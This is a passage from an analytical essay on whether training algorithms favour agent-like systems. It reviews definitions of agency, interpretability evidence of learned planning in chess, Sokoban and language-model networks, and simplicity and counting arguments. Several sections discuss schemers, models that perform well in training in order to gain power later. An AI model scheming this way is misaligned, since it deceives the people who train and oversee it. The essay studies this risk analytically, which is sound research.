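Requiring an explicit objective may exclude people. Hubinger and colleagues use human brains, produced by evolution, as their main example of mesa-optimisers, and refer to an objective function stored in the brain. But nobody has located such a function, and people often choose by weighing several considerations without giving each option a single score. A definition that excluded people would be too narrow for most discussions of AI risk.

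The search requirement is also open to doubt. Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that their ultimate worry is optimisation toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. A network might steadily push the world in one direction through well-tuned habits, without searching, while another might search only for the neatest way to phrase a sentence.

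Researchers who study trained networks have therefore used looser definitions. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) counts a system as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does. The system doesn't need an explicit objective or a separate model of the world.

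Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, distinguish having a plan from searching for one. They define a plan as a sequence of future actions. A network causally represents its plan if a simple model can read the plan from the network's activations and editing those activations changes the network's later actions to match. To search, the network must also generate several plans, which may be incomplete, evaluate their predicted outcomes and select the highest-valued one.

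Switching between these definitions can reverse the conclusion about whether a learning algorithm is biased toward agents. Suppose researchers could inspect every controller that fits the vacuum cleaner's training data and found the following shares.

| What an agent must have | Learner | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A plan that affects its actions | 80% | 40% | 2 |
| Several plans, compared by predicted outcome | 30% | 30% | 1 |
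| Several plans, compared using an explicit objective | 2% | 8% | 0.25 |

This learner tends to return controllers with plans but rarely ones with an explicit objective. Describing it only as biased toward "planning" would leave out how rarely the controllers have explicit objectives, which matters more.

### The agent structure problem

Another approach is to treat agent-like structure as a matter of degree and ask how much of it good performance requires, as *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* does. It quotes Scott Garrabrant's version of the question, whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and builds on a 2022 post by John Wentworth describing the kind of theorem that might answer it. The aim is to find conditions under which any system that passes a behavioural test must have a certain internal structure.

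The proposed structure has three parts. A world model starts out uninformed about the environment and updates as observations arrive. A planning module identifies candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. A representation of the agent's values then selects the preferred outcome. The formalisation is meant to cover systems that only roughly resemble this structure, not just ideal utility maximisers.

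It then outlines what a theorem might look like. To test a policy, we run it in every environment in some class and measure its overall performance after t steps. The class has to be varied. If it contained only mazes without loops, a policy with no interesting structure could always get out by following the left-hand wall.

Good performance doesn't guarantee that a policy searches or plans internally, because an enormous look-up table could list the right action for every history. The formalisation therefore limits the length of a policy's description. With four possible observations at each step, a table needs about a million rows to cover every history of ten observations, so as histories get longer, it soon exceeds any fixed limit. But the limit must be high enough to allow at least one agent, or every policy within it might perform badly.

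Write s(π) for the degree of agent structure in a policy π, with 0 for a look-up table, say, and 1 for an ideal agent. Suppose π has a description of at most ℓ bits and falls short of ideal performance by at most ε after t steps. The desired result is a function f such that

s(π) ≥ f(ℓ, t, ε)

for every such policy. This would be true but useless if f were always zero. The hope is that f rises toward 1 as the test gets longer, the permitted shortfall gets smaller, and the limit on length comes down toward the length of an agent. It might not. Some policies might perform perfectly without any agent structure, or the answer might depend on which quantity changes first.

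Nobody has defined s. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* acknowledges that its central claim is not yet even a conjecture, because it gives the input and output types of most of its functions but doesn't define the functions themselves. A claim of bias based on this approach would need s to identify the agentic set, which would consist of the weight settings whose policies have a degree of structure above some threshold. Without s, we can't calculate either side of the ratio.

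Defining s is hard partly because a system need not keep its three parts separate. Suppose a program starts with a rough plan, then repeatedly generates a few possible worlds that fit its observations, adjusts the plan slightly to work better in them, and discards those worlds. After enough repetitions, it may reach the same plan as a program that first built a complete world model and then planned with it, but it never stores its overall beliefs about the world. A measure based on detecting separate parts would give this program a low score, while one based on detecting the use of information about the world might give it a high score.

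A theorem of this kind would also not show that a learner is biased toward agents. If every policy that fits in the vacuum cleaner's network and cleans a sufficiently varied set of flats had a high degree of structure, all the baseline's solutions would be agents too, so the ratio would be one. The theorem would still matter to anyone worried about what training produces, and *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* presents the project partly as a way to formalise arguments about how many models are schemers or mesa-optimisers.

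### Look-ahead in a chess network

Although s is undefined, researchers can look for parts of the structure in particular networks, mainly with probes, patching and ablation. A probe is a small model trained to read a piece of information from a network's activations. Patching replaces some activations with those the network produced for a different input. Ablation sets part of the computation to zero. A successful probe shows that the information is there, while patching and ablation test whether the network uses it.

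The chess engine Leela Chess Zero combines a neural network with a tree search written by programmers. The whole engine meets the definition of an optimiser by design, since it searches through possible moves and scores them by the predicted result of the game. It is less clear whether the network also learned to search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network on its own. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters, and it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Without the tree search, it chooses each move in a single pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess.

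Jenner and colleagues selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version did not. Each puzzle has one best line of play, with at least a first move, the opponent's reply and a third move. They then changed each position slightly, in a way that affected the network's choice of move greatly but the weaker version's only slightly. They ran the network on the changed position and patched the resulting activations into its computation for the original position, one square and one layer at a time.

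The square where the third move would land was unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88, enough to lower a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Apart from the changed square and the square where the first move lands, the largest effect of patching any other square averaged 0.55.

They also found a component that passes information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting a single number in it to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles. A probe identified the third move's destination square with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on a network with random weights.

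This is good evidence that the network represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. It doesn't show that the network searches, because Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play and did not test whether the network compares several lines. They also chose difficult positions in which look-ahead was especially likely.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) tested whether the network uses alternative lines, based on 609 puzzles with two good lines where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line. This suggests that the later consequences of both lines affect the choice, which is closer to a search. Cruz also found weak traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh.

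Cruz cautions that the experiments can't settle whether the network plans or uses sophisticated pattern matching. The experiments also don't identify an objective that the network uses to score the two lines. The network might estimate the chance of winning for each line, or separate patterns might add support to each first move without any common score.

Even if the network finds the best move by looking ahead, it may not make that move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) calculated which move the network would have chosen if its computation had stopped at each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and 23,601 solved ones.

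Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. The same squares mattered, and probes could still decode the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. But the last layers favoured safe play, and in 68 per cent of cases the network replaced the correct move with a quiet one. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations to make the network respond less to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles.

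The network also has a second output that predicts the result of the game. In 97 per cent of forgotten puzzles, this output was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose. So the network can evaluate positions by their chance of winning, but this evaluation doesn't always determine its choice. Under the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, the network may contain a search without, as a whole, selecting whatever scores highest. The inference in *Behavior versus structure* that a system with agent-like structure will behave like an agent in general also seems wrong.

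### Planning in Sokoban

The strongest evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle where a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of network called DRC, which runs three layers three times before each move. It is trained by model-free reinforcement learning, meaning its designers don't give it a model of the game to plan with.

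Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the network would later push a box off each square, and in which direction. Although each probe used the activations at only one square, the probes did far better than similar ones given only the board. Together, their predictions formed paths from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network first formed an attractive route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first proved impossible. Bush and colleagues also report that they could steer the network by editing these plans. They compare the network's method to a search that works forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

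In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used a similar probe on difficult levels. It predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 per cent accuracy. When the researchers edited the activations to change a box's direction, the network acted accordingly in 49 per cent of cases. This rose to 83 per cent when they counted a case as a success if the edit worked for at least one of the three other directions. They concluded that the network causally represents its plan but, with low confidence, that it doesn't search. They had found no evidence that it represents several plans at once, and a probe for the value of each plan had failed.

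A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), suggests the opposite. The researchers read the plan directly from the network's activations, without probes. They identified 59 groups of activations, called path channels, most of which represent movement in a particular direction. When they removed the information these channels carry from one step to the next, the share of levels the network solved fell by 57.6 per cent. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

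They then worked out from the weights how the network builds a plan. It starts short paths at the boxes and the targets and extends them one square at a time. When a path meets an obstacle, negative activations spread back along it and erase its last few steps, so another path can take over. If two paths would push a box in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker. To test this, the researchers cut the connections responsible for the suppression on a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active.

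The Sokoban network's options are partial paths, which it builds, prunes and selects among. This meets the looser definition of planning and seems close enough to a search, even though the network rarely compares two complete plans.

The network's objective is harder to identify. In training, it loses 0.1 points for every step, so shorter solutions earn more. Taufeeque and colleagues liken the strength of a path's activations to an estimate of the path's value, but this strength doesn't reflect the path's length. The network usually takes the shorter of two routes only because that route connects a box to a target first, much as the vacuum cleaner finds the nearest dust without measuring distances. By exploiting this, the researchers could make the network take the longer route.

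Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is an agentic mesa-optimiser and that its learned value differs harmlessly from the training reward. This conclusion is reasonable if activations that mark targets as good and obstacles as bad count as an explicit objective. The evidence is weaker if the objective must be a function that scores each plan, because the preference for short routes is part of the search procedure.

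The 2025 study also provides a little evidence about the learner. The researchers trained four more networks from different random starting points, and all four had the same path channels, extended paths in the same way and suppressed weaker paths in the same way. If only half of training runs produced such networks, four out of four would happen about 6 per cent of the time. This suggests that the learner produces planners in most runs on this task. But showing a bias toward planners requires a baseline: how many of the weight settings that solve Sokoban equally well contain a planner. Nobody seems to have estimated this.

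### Planning in language models

A language model produces text one token at a time. It might choose each token without regard to what comes later, or it might prepare for a particular word in advance. Predicting the later word from the model's activations doesn't show that the model prepared for it. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, but the task requires no planning.

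It proposes two conditions instead. An internal representation of a future word must cause the model to write that word later, and also to write a context in which the word fits. For example, if a model is preparing to write "umbrella", the representation should make it write "an" rather than "a" before the word.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* identifies only one earlier case of causal evidence of this kind, a 2025 experiment on rhyming couplets. The researchers found representations of the rhyming word the model was going to use. When they altered these representations, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it. *ParaScopes* (2025), which studies what a model's activations reveal about upcoming text, counts this experiment among the strongest evidence for planning in language models.

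The couplet experiment is evidence that the model has a plan and uses it. It doesn't show that the model compared several rhymes by predicting how each line would turn out. The plan also covers only one line of verse. A model could meet both conditions in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* while considering only one candidate word and having no objective beyond making the line rhyme.

Such plans may also be less common than probes suggest. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes representations compatible with planning, which a probe can detect, from places in the network where a plan causally affects the output, which patching can identify. Every Qwen3 model it tested up to 32 billion parameters, and every Llama-3 model up to 70 billion, had information compatible with planning at the line break. However, patching showed that these models relied throughout on the token for the last word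 instead. All of them would be in the agentic set if probes alone decided membership, but this evidence would not put any of them there if a plan had to affect the output.

Different training might change this. *ParaScopes* cites a finding by Li and colleagues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers people prefer, changes how the model represents future text. If so, results from models trained only to predict text may not apply to models trained further.

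Many recent language models also reason in writing before they answer. Suppose a model writes out three ways to fix a bug, predicts what each would break, and chooses the one that breaks least. The text contains options, a comparison and an objective, so the model appears to satisfy every part of the definition in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. Whether this search is internal depends on whether we count the written reasoning as part of the system or only a single pass through the network. Even if we count the writing, the model may have settled on its answer before writing anything. An experimenter could test this by editing the written predictions and checking whether the model then chooses a different fix.

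## Does a preference for simple solutions favour agents under each definition?

People who expect training to produce agents often argue that learning algorithms favour simple solutions and that agents are simple. Whether agents are simple depends on which systems count as agents, and the three definitions often classify the same system differently. The table applies them to six systems whose training has stopped. Under the causal definition, retraining does not count as adapting.

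| System | Intentional-stance definition | Causal definition | Mechanistic definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up table that acts optimally | Yes. It behaves exactly like a perfect planner with the same goal. | No, if it is optimal only for the original environment. Its entries stay the same when its actions have new effects. | No. It retrieves an action without comparing any options. |
| Reactive game-playing network | Yes, if computation is free. "It wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. | No. It plays the same moves when the rules for winning change. | No, unless it has learned to look ahead within a single pass. |
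| Frozen planner | Yes. Its goal predicts its actions. | No, if its model of the world is frozen too. It plans for effects that its actions no longer have. | Yes. It compares plans using a stored objective. |
| System that learns within a run | Yes, once it has learned. Before that, its actions may look random. | Yes. It changes its habits when its actions have new effects. | Not necessarily. It may adapt by trial and error. |
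| Wall-following maze solver | No. "Turn right at a wall" predicts its path better than a goal does. | No. It would keep to its rule even if the rule no longer led to the exit. | No. It compares no routes. |
| Planner whose goal changes at random | Only if the observer allows goals to change, and they don't change too often. | No, if its model is frozen. Otherwise yes, though the changes of goal make this hard to detect. | Yes. At any moment it compares plans using its current objective. |

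Only the wall-follower gets the same firm answer from all three definitions.

The goal-switching model of Orseau and colleagues gives a rough idea of how often the last planner can change its goal. With four candidate goals, a change at step 50 lowers the log likelihood of the agent description by about ln 51 + ln 4, or 5.3. Each later step raises it by at most ln 4, or 1.4, relative to guessing at random. The planner therefore has to keep each goal for about four steps before its goals explain its path better than chance, and for longer if a simple reactive rule also predicts the path well.

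### A look-up table, a planner and a wall-follower

A simplicity prior gives a solution a weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its shortest description in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Suppose a robot in a maze receives one bit at each step (whether there is a wall in front of it) and returns one bit (whether to turn or go forward). A run lasts 20 steps. A full look-up table needs an entry for every history of observations the robot might have when it acts. It doesn't need to list past actions, because the table itself determines them. There are 2 possible histories at the first step, 4 at the second and 2^20 at the last, so the number of one-bit entries is

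2 + 4 + … + 2^20 = 2^21 − 2 = 2,097,150.

Suppose that a planner takes 10,000 bits and a wall-follower takes 200. The planner then has 2^2,087,150 times the weight of the table, so the prior effectively rules out the table. But the wall-follower has 2^9,800 (about 10^2,950) times the weight of the planner.

Suppose these three are the only solutions that might fit the training data, and that the baseline makes each fitting solution equally likely. In mazes that the wall-follower can solve, the learner almost always returns it. The ratio is then close to zero under both the intentional-stance definition, which counts the table and the planner as agents, and the mechanistic definition, which counts only the planner.

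In mazes where following the wall fails, the learner almost always returns the planner. Under the intentional-stance definition, the table and the planner are both agents, so the ratio is 1. Under the mechanistic definition, only the planner is an agent. The learner then returns an agent with probability nearly 1 and the baseline does so with probability 1/2, so the ratio is about 2. The same prior can therefore favour agents, disfavour them or do neither, depending on the mazes and the definition.

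Under the causal definition, neither the table nor a planner with a frozen model is an agent, so the ratio is zero divided by zero. We can get a definite answer by adding a planner that detects miswired wheels and corrects for them, which takes 500 more bits. If the wiring never changes in training, the extra code is useless, and the prior works against agents by giving this planner 2^500 times less weight than the ordinary one.

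But adapting can also save bits. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a system needs less information built in if it works out the important features of its environment while running. If a stored map takes up 3,000 of the planner's 10,000 bits, replacing it with 1,000 bits of code that learns the map makes the planner 2,000 bits shorter. The new planner would also adapt if someone moved the walls, so here the prior favours an agent in the causal sense.

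### Whether search compresses a policy

The best-known argument that simplicity favours agents comes from Hubinger and colleagues and concerns the mechanistic definition. Some tasks require a very complex policy, but learners generally favour simpler solutions. A program that searches compresses the policy it carries out, because it stores a method for finding good actions instead of the actions themselves. In chess, for example, a tree search guided by rules of thumb works well in an enormous number of positions.

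They don't expect a preference for simple solutions to favour agents on every task. Simple rules are enough to play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a learner doesn't need to produce a search algorithm. If the task is to memorise random labels, there is no pattern to compress.

The main example is a learner that must get through one long, complicated maze. A list of all the turns would be long, but a general method for finding a path is fairly short. A learner that strongly favours short programs might therefore return a search program that solves every maze, even though the learner trained on only one.

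The example supports a general method over a list, but the compression argument favours search only when no simpler rule works. Suppose the maze requires 1,000 choices between left and right, so the list takes 1,000 bits. The 200-bit wall-follower is shorter, and it also solves every other maze in which wall-following works. A basic route search is a short program too, so a planner for this task may need far fewer than 10,000 bits. But even if it needed only 300, the wall-follower would have 2^100 (about 10^30) times the planner's weight.

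Hubinger and colleagues also give an argument based on the variety of situations. They measure optimisation in bits, one for each time a process halves the set of candidates. Suppose the environment has N kinds of situation, each of which requires a completely different policy. The learner has P bits of optimisation to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on producing a solution that does x bits of its own optimisation in each situation, and divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then gets

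(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total.

Suppose P is 10,000, f(x) is 100x, and x can be at most 100. With 10 situations, a learner that puts everything into built-in habits provides 1,000 bits for each, while a learner that puts everything into search provides only 100. With 1,000 situations, habits provide 10 bits each and search still provides 100. Search becomes the better choice once there are more than 100 situations.

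Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. One is that the difficulty of finding a good optimiser doesn't depend on N. Even if the assumptions hold, the model shows only that search improves performance in varied environments. It doesn't show that a learner favours search among solutions that perform equally well. In sufficiently varied environments, searchers may also make up most of the fitting solutions in the baseline, which would put the ratio close to 1.

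### Search when computation is limited

Program length, the measure used so far, ignores how long a program runs. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on length to favour solutions that search, but they expect a penalty on running time to disfavour them, because the learner could instead work out useful rules in advance and store them. They also speculate that the smallest circuit that solves a problem never contains a search of this kind.

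Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search*, argues that training a neural network is much more like the second case. Human programmers look for short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's. An extreme example is sorting a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. This is one of the shortest ways to sort, but a list of 20 items has about 2.4 × 10^18 orderings. Training a network, by contrast, fixes the amount of computation and looks for the weights that make the best use of it. A search would take up computation and memory that a better set of rules could use.

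Vendrov imagines a limit of 50 consecutive steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, or 5 billion operations in total. The maze robot has 4^20, or about a trillion, possible sequences of observations and actions. A planner that used just one operation on each would exceed the limit more than 200 times over. But a softer penalty would make little difference. If we divided each program's weight by its running time, a trillion operations would add only 40 bits to the planner's 10,000.

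Vendrov's argument applies only to search, defined as evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best, and not to other kinds of goal-directed behaviour. Vendrov allows that gradient descent might favour systems that work like a thermostat, which compares the current temperature with the desired one and acts on the difference. Gradient descent might also favour search in tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes.

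Wentworth replied to Vendrov that this is the wrong notion of search, because the arguments about mesa-optimisers depend on general problem solving, meaning a process that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Listing actions and checking their consequences is one very inefficient way to do this. People mostly solve hard problems by thinking about subproblems, abstractions and analogies.

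Suppose the maze robot can be in only 100 positions and knows which one it is in. A planner can then work backward from the last step and compare two actions for each position at each of the 20 steps, which takes 2,000 comparisons instead of a trillion operations. The budget therefore excludes only inefficient planners in this maze, though it might still exclude every planner in a game as large as Go.

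Generality can also make a solution shorter. Suppose the general solver takes 10,000 bits plus 100 bits to specify each kind of problem, while a special-purpose rule takes 1,000 bits for each kind. The solver is shorter if there are at least 12 kinds of problem. Wentworth also argues that search has a recursive structure. A vacuum cleaner that can find a route from the kitchen to the bedroom can use the same method for each leg, from the kitchen to the hall and from the hall to the bedroom. But a vacuum cleaner with one simple task may never face 12 kinds of problem.

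Another reader objected that Wentworth's definition seems to include look-up tables. Wentworth answered that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems. That doesn't exclude every table, because a large enough one could answer a great many problems. We could exclude large tables by requiring the method to be short, but "agents are short" would then be partly true by definition.

Much of this dispute is about which systems count as agents. A network that plays a strategy game well using learned rules would not be searching in Vendrov's sense, and Vendrov suggests that AlphaStar, which plays StarCraft II, is probably such a network. AlphaStar would very likely still be an agent under the intentional-stance definition, because the goal of winning explains so much of what it does. So even if gradient descent disfavours search, it may favour agents under that definition.

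Wentworth's general solver may also satisfy the causal definition, but only if people can give it new facts about the effects of its actions as well as new goals. If it accepted any goal but had a fixed model of the world, it would keep planning around the old effects after they had changed. Kenton and colleagues remark that it is easy to tell a person about such a change in ordinary language.

Which kind of simplicity gradient descent favours is also a factual question. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments* distinguishes the length of the code needed to rewrite a network's algorithm in a programming language from the number of parameters the network uses to run it. These can differ when an algorithm repeats a step. Suppose one step of a search takes 2,000 parameters and must run ten times. In code, a loop adds almost nothing to the length. A network that passes its input once through a series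 of different layers needs a separate copy of the step for each run, or 20,000 parameters in total.

A recurrent network needs only one copy because it uses the same layers repeatedly. This fits Hubinger and colleagues' expectation that recurrent networks are more likely to learn search, and it may help explain why researchers have found such clear planning in the Sokoban network. The comparison is only suggestive, since planning also helps more in Sokoban than in most tasks.

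One reader of Vendrov's post argued that behaviours with shorter descriptions take up more of the space of weights, so training is more likely to find them. Vendrov's counterexample was a model consisting of a single square matrix, whose behaviour generally has no shorter description than the matrix itself. That seems right for the matrix, but ordinary networks can have idle neurons. Buzaglo and colleagues use this to explain why vastly more weight settings produce functions that need few neurons. Needing few neurons is not the same as having a short program, so the evidence that networks favour simple functions does not show that they favour search.

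### What the counting argument counts

Some people argue that training is likely to produce schemers because so many goals would lead a model to scheme. A model with almost any long-term goal might perform well in training to gain power later, whereas an honest model needs a fairly specific goal. Carlsmith calls this the counting argument.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalise. They consider a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, so 19,999^(100,000,000 − 992) functions agree with the examples. A function chosen at random from these would get a new sum right about once in 20,000 tries, yet the network learned to add pairs it had never seen.

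Networks can represent the bad functions, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain the success either. Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

This is a good objection to treating all functions as equally likely. We already knew that random weights produce some functions far more often than others, so counting functions is a poor way to predict what training will produce. It is also a poor way to argue for agents of any kind. If training fixes 1,000 of the maze robot's 2,097,150 entries, 2^2,096,150 policies still fit, and nearly all of them behave arbitrarily, rather than plan, in the situations that training left out.

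Carlsmith replied that giving substantial probability to overfitting would have been reasonable before anyone had tested it. Suppose a city has far more cinemas than golf courses, and we learn that Bob went golfing. This shows that counting cinemas gave the wrong answer about his afternoon, but it tells us little about which kind of restaurant he prefers. To apply the lesson about overfitting to schemers, we would need to know what property SGD prefers, and whether honest models have more of it. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but then we have to ask which models are simpler instead of comparing numbers of goals.

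Hubinger gave a more precise reply to Belrose and Pope by changing what is counted. Imagine an infinite string of bits in which each bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a computer that runs whatever program it finds at the start. A given n-bit program appears at the start of a fraction 2^−n of all strings, whatever bits come afterwards. Suppose that a program that generalises takes n bits. An overfitting program takes 2n bits for its basic logic and m more to determine its answers on new inputs. There are 2^m ways to choose those last bits, and each resulting program has weight 2^−(2n+m). Their combined weight is

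2^m × 2^−(2n+m) = 2^−2n,

which is still less than 2^−n. Counting in this way correctly predicts that the learner will generalise.

The same calculation can favour schemers. Suppose an honest model's goal takes a = 50 bits, while a schemer needs l = 40 bits to have some long-term goal and b = 30 more to determine which one. Each particular schemer then has a weight of 2^−70, about a million times less than the honest model's 2^−50. But if every way of filling in the 30 bits gives a long-term goal, there are 2^30 schemers, and their combined weight is 2^−40, or 1,024 times that of the honest model.

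Belrose objected that this isn't indifference, because it gives exponentially more weight to short programs, and that deep learning doesn't resemble the theoretical model. Whether to call it "indifference" seems unimportant. The calculation does treat every bit alike, but which programs are short depends on the choice of computer that reads the bits. The doubt about deep learning is more serious. Hubinger regards the calculation as a reasonable first approximation because networks generally don't overfit, but many other priors would also favour networks that generalise.

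Adding up weights also changes the earlier result about look-up tables. A table that acts optimally after every history must have all 2,097,150 entries right. But if training checks only 1,000 entries, the others can be anything, and the tables that fit have a combined weight of about 2^−1,000, apart from a small constant factor. The planner's weight is only 2^−10,000, so it outweighs the tables only after training has checked about 10,000 entries, which takes at least 500 runs of 20 steps. With less data, the prior favours the tables as a group, even though each one is very complex. Nearly all of them act arbitrarily on new histories, so they would not be agents under the intentional-stance definition if we judged them over a broad range of situations.

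The counting argument doesn't show that learners prefer agents, because Hubinger's calculation gives the schemer and the honest model the same world model and search procedure, and Carlsmith assumes that the models under discussion are goal-directed. We can use similar reasoning to compare planners with other solutions, but the effect is limited. Suppose 100 of the maze planner's 10,000 bits specify its goal. Even if every possible goal led to the right behaviour in training, leaving the goal free would save only those 100 bits. The planners' combined weight would be 2^−9,900, and the wall-follower would still have 2^9,700 times as much.

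Carlsmith argues that simpler goals probably save very few parameters in real networks. A capable model needs concepts such as honesty anyway to understand what its trainers want, so giving it a goal may require only a pointer to a concept it already has. If there are 2^50 concepts, an average pointer needs at most 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal would save at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

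Whether 50 bits is small depends on how the learner treats simplicity. If simpler goals help only because they free parameters for other uses, 50 bits would probably have a negligible effect on performance. Under a prior of 2^−ℓ, 50 bits changes the weight by a factor of about 10^15. Carlsmith notes that, with such a strong preference, we should expect a model trained to collect gold coins to care about hydrogen if maximising hydrogen happened to be the simplest long-term goal. Carlsmith doubts this, which suggests that 2^−ℓ exaggerates how strongly training selects for simple goals.

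Belrose and Pope also question whether goals are the right things to count. They think that attributing a goal to a system is a way of summarising its behaviour. This is close to the intentional-stance definition, under which several goals may describe the same policy, so counting goals could count that policy several times. Under the mechanistic definition, two programs with different stored goals are different solutions even if they always act alike, so counting goals makes more sense.

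A program's stored goal can be a poor description of its behaviour. In one of their examples, a hospital program uses a language model to generate N plans for an operation, then picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. The program searches using an explicit objective. But as N grows, they expect it to find plans that exploit errors in the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. A count of programs that search would include this one, even though someone who assumed it wanted to avoid lawsuits would predict its behaviour badly.

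### When the definition already contains the bias

Belrose and Pope warn that "simple" can become just another word for "likely". If we choose a language that gives short descriptions to likely solutions, then a learner prefers simple solutions by definition. Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and sets it aside. A similar problem can arise when simplicity is part of the definition of an agent.

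In their general version, Orseau and colleagues suggest giving a device of length ℓ a weight of 2^−ℓ, and consider a similar prior for reward functions. A system is therefore more likely to count as an agent if a short goal explains its behaviour. A short goal, together with a program that plans for any goal, is also a fairly short description of the whole policy, so if we ignore computation, the agentic set contains only fairly short policies. A learner that favours short policies will therefore favour this set to some extent, whatever else is true of agents.

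Suppose 10 per cent of the baseline's fitting solutions are short, compared with 80 per cent of the learner's. Suppose also that, within each length class, the learner returns agents as often as the baseline does. The table compares three definitions.

| What an agent must be | Agents among short solutions | Agents among long solutions | Learner | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something that a short goal explains | 50% | 0% | 40% | 5% | 8 |
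| Something defined without regard to length | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Something hard to compress | 0% | 20% | 4% | 18% | 0.22 |

The ratio of 8 in the top row comes entirely from the learner's preference for short solutions (80 per cent divided by 10 per cent). The learner does return more of these agents than the baseline, but the ratio would be the same for any set that contained only short solutions and made up the same share of them under the learner and the baseline. To find out whether the learner favours agents for any other reason, we should compare agents with non-agents of the same length. Here, half the short solutions are agents under both, so the ratio among short solutions is 1.

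How much of the bias is built in depends on whether the definition and the learner measure length in the same way. AlphaGo's policy network has a goal that is short to describe, but it has many weights. A learner that favours networks with few parameters might avoid it, even though the intentional-stance definition very probably counts it as an agent. The two measures overlap most when both ignore running time. With a realistic limit on computation, a short goal may require a very long program, and the built-in bias could disappear or reverse.

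The causal and mechanistic definitions don't refer to description length. If a learner that favours short programs returned more agents under either, that would be a discovery about how short a program can be and still adapt or search. The extra agents could still be due to the tasks rather than the learner, as in the maze example.

The opposite result follows from defining agents as hard to compress. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) describes a definition that excludes anything whose behaviour a short formula can describe. The amount of information needed to describe an agent's history must keep growing in proportion to time. A learner that favours short programs would then tend to be biased against agents, as in the bottom row of the table. The growth condition can't be enough on its own, since a robot that decides every move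 by tossing a coin also satisfies it.

Kapelko's own proposal, based on a balance between curiosity and control over the environment, leads to the claim that agentic functions are a vanishingly small fraction of all functions. To count as agentic in the calculation, a function must be within ε of an ideal value at each of n points, where possible values range from 0 to M. The fraction that qualifies is about (2ε/M)^n, which is 10^−100 if 2ε/M is 0.1 and n is 100. But the same formula gives the fraction of functions close to any other single function, agentic or not, so it doesn't show that agents are especially rare.

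Kosoy's measure contains both tendencies. It subtracts the length of the goal, so policies with simpler goals score higher, but a policy can't score much more than its own length. A threshold of 5,000 bits would exclude the 200-bit wall-follower and almost every other short policy, however well a goal explained it. A learner that strongly prefers short programs could appear biased against agents when compared with a baseline that has more long policies, because it would rarely return anything long enough to qualify.

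## If agency depends on the observer, is the claim of a bias ill-posed?

Observers who choose different goals, priors or definitions can reach opposite verdicts about the same learner. In the two-place example, changing the allowed rewards and the time horizon was enough. One might conclude that there is no bias toward agents for anyone to discover, and that the claim is ill-posed. The argument goes like this:

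1. Whether a solution belongs to the agentic set depends on a frame, meaning the choices that an observer fixes before judging agency, such as the system's boundary, the variables, the allowed goals and the rival explanations.
2. No frame is privileged over the others.
3. A fact about a learner should not vary with who describes it.
4. So there is no fact about whether a learner is biased toward agents.

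"Ill-posed" could mean three things here. The claim might have no truth value because something is missing from it, just as "the train is faster" leaves out what the train is faster than. It might have several truth values, one for each frame, as "it is past noon" can be true in Delhi and false in London at the same moment. Or its truth value might flip with a small, seemingly unimportant change, such as raising the threshold for agency from 0.50 to 0.52. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others.

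### What goes into a frame

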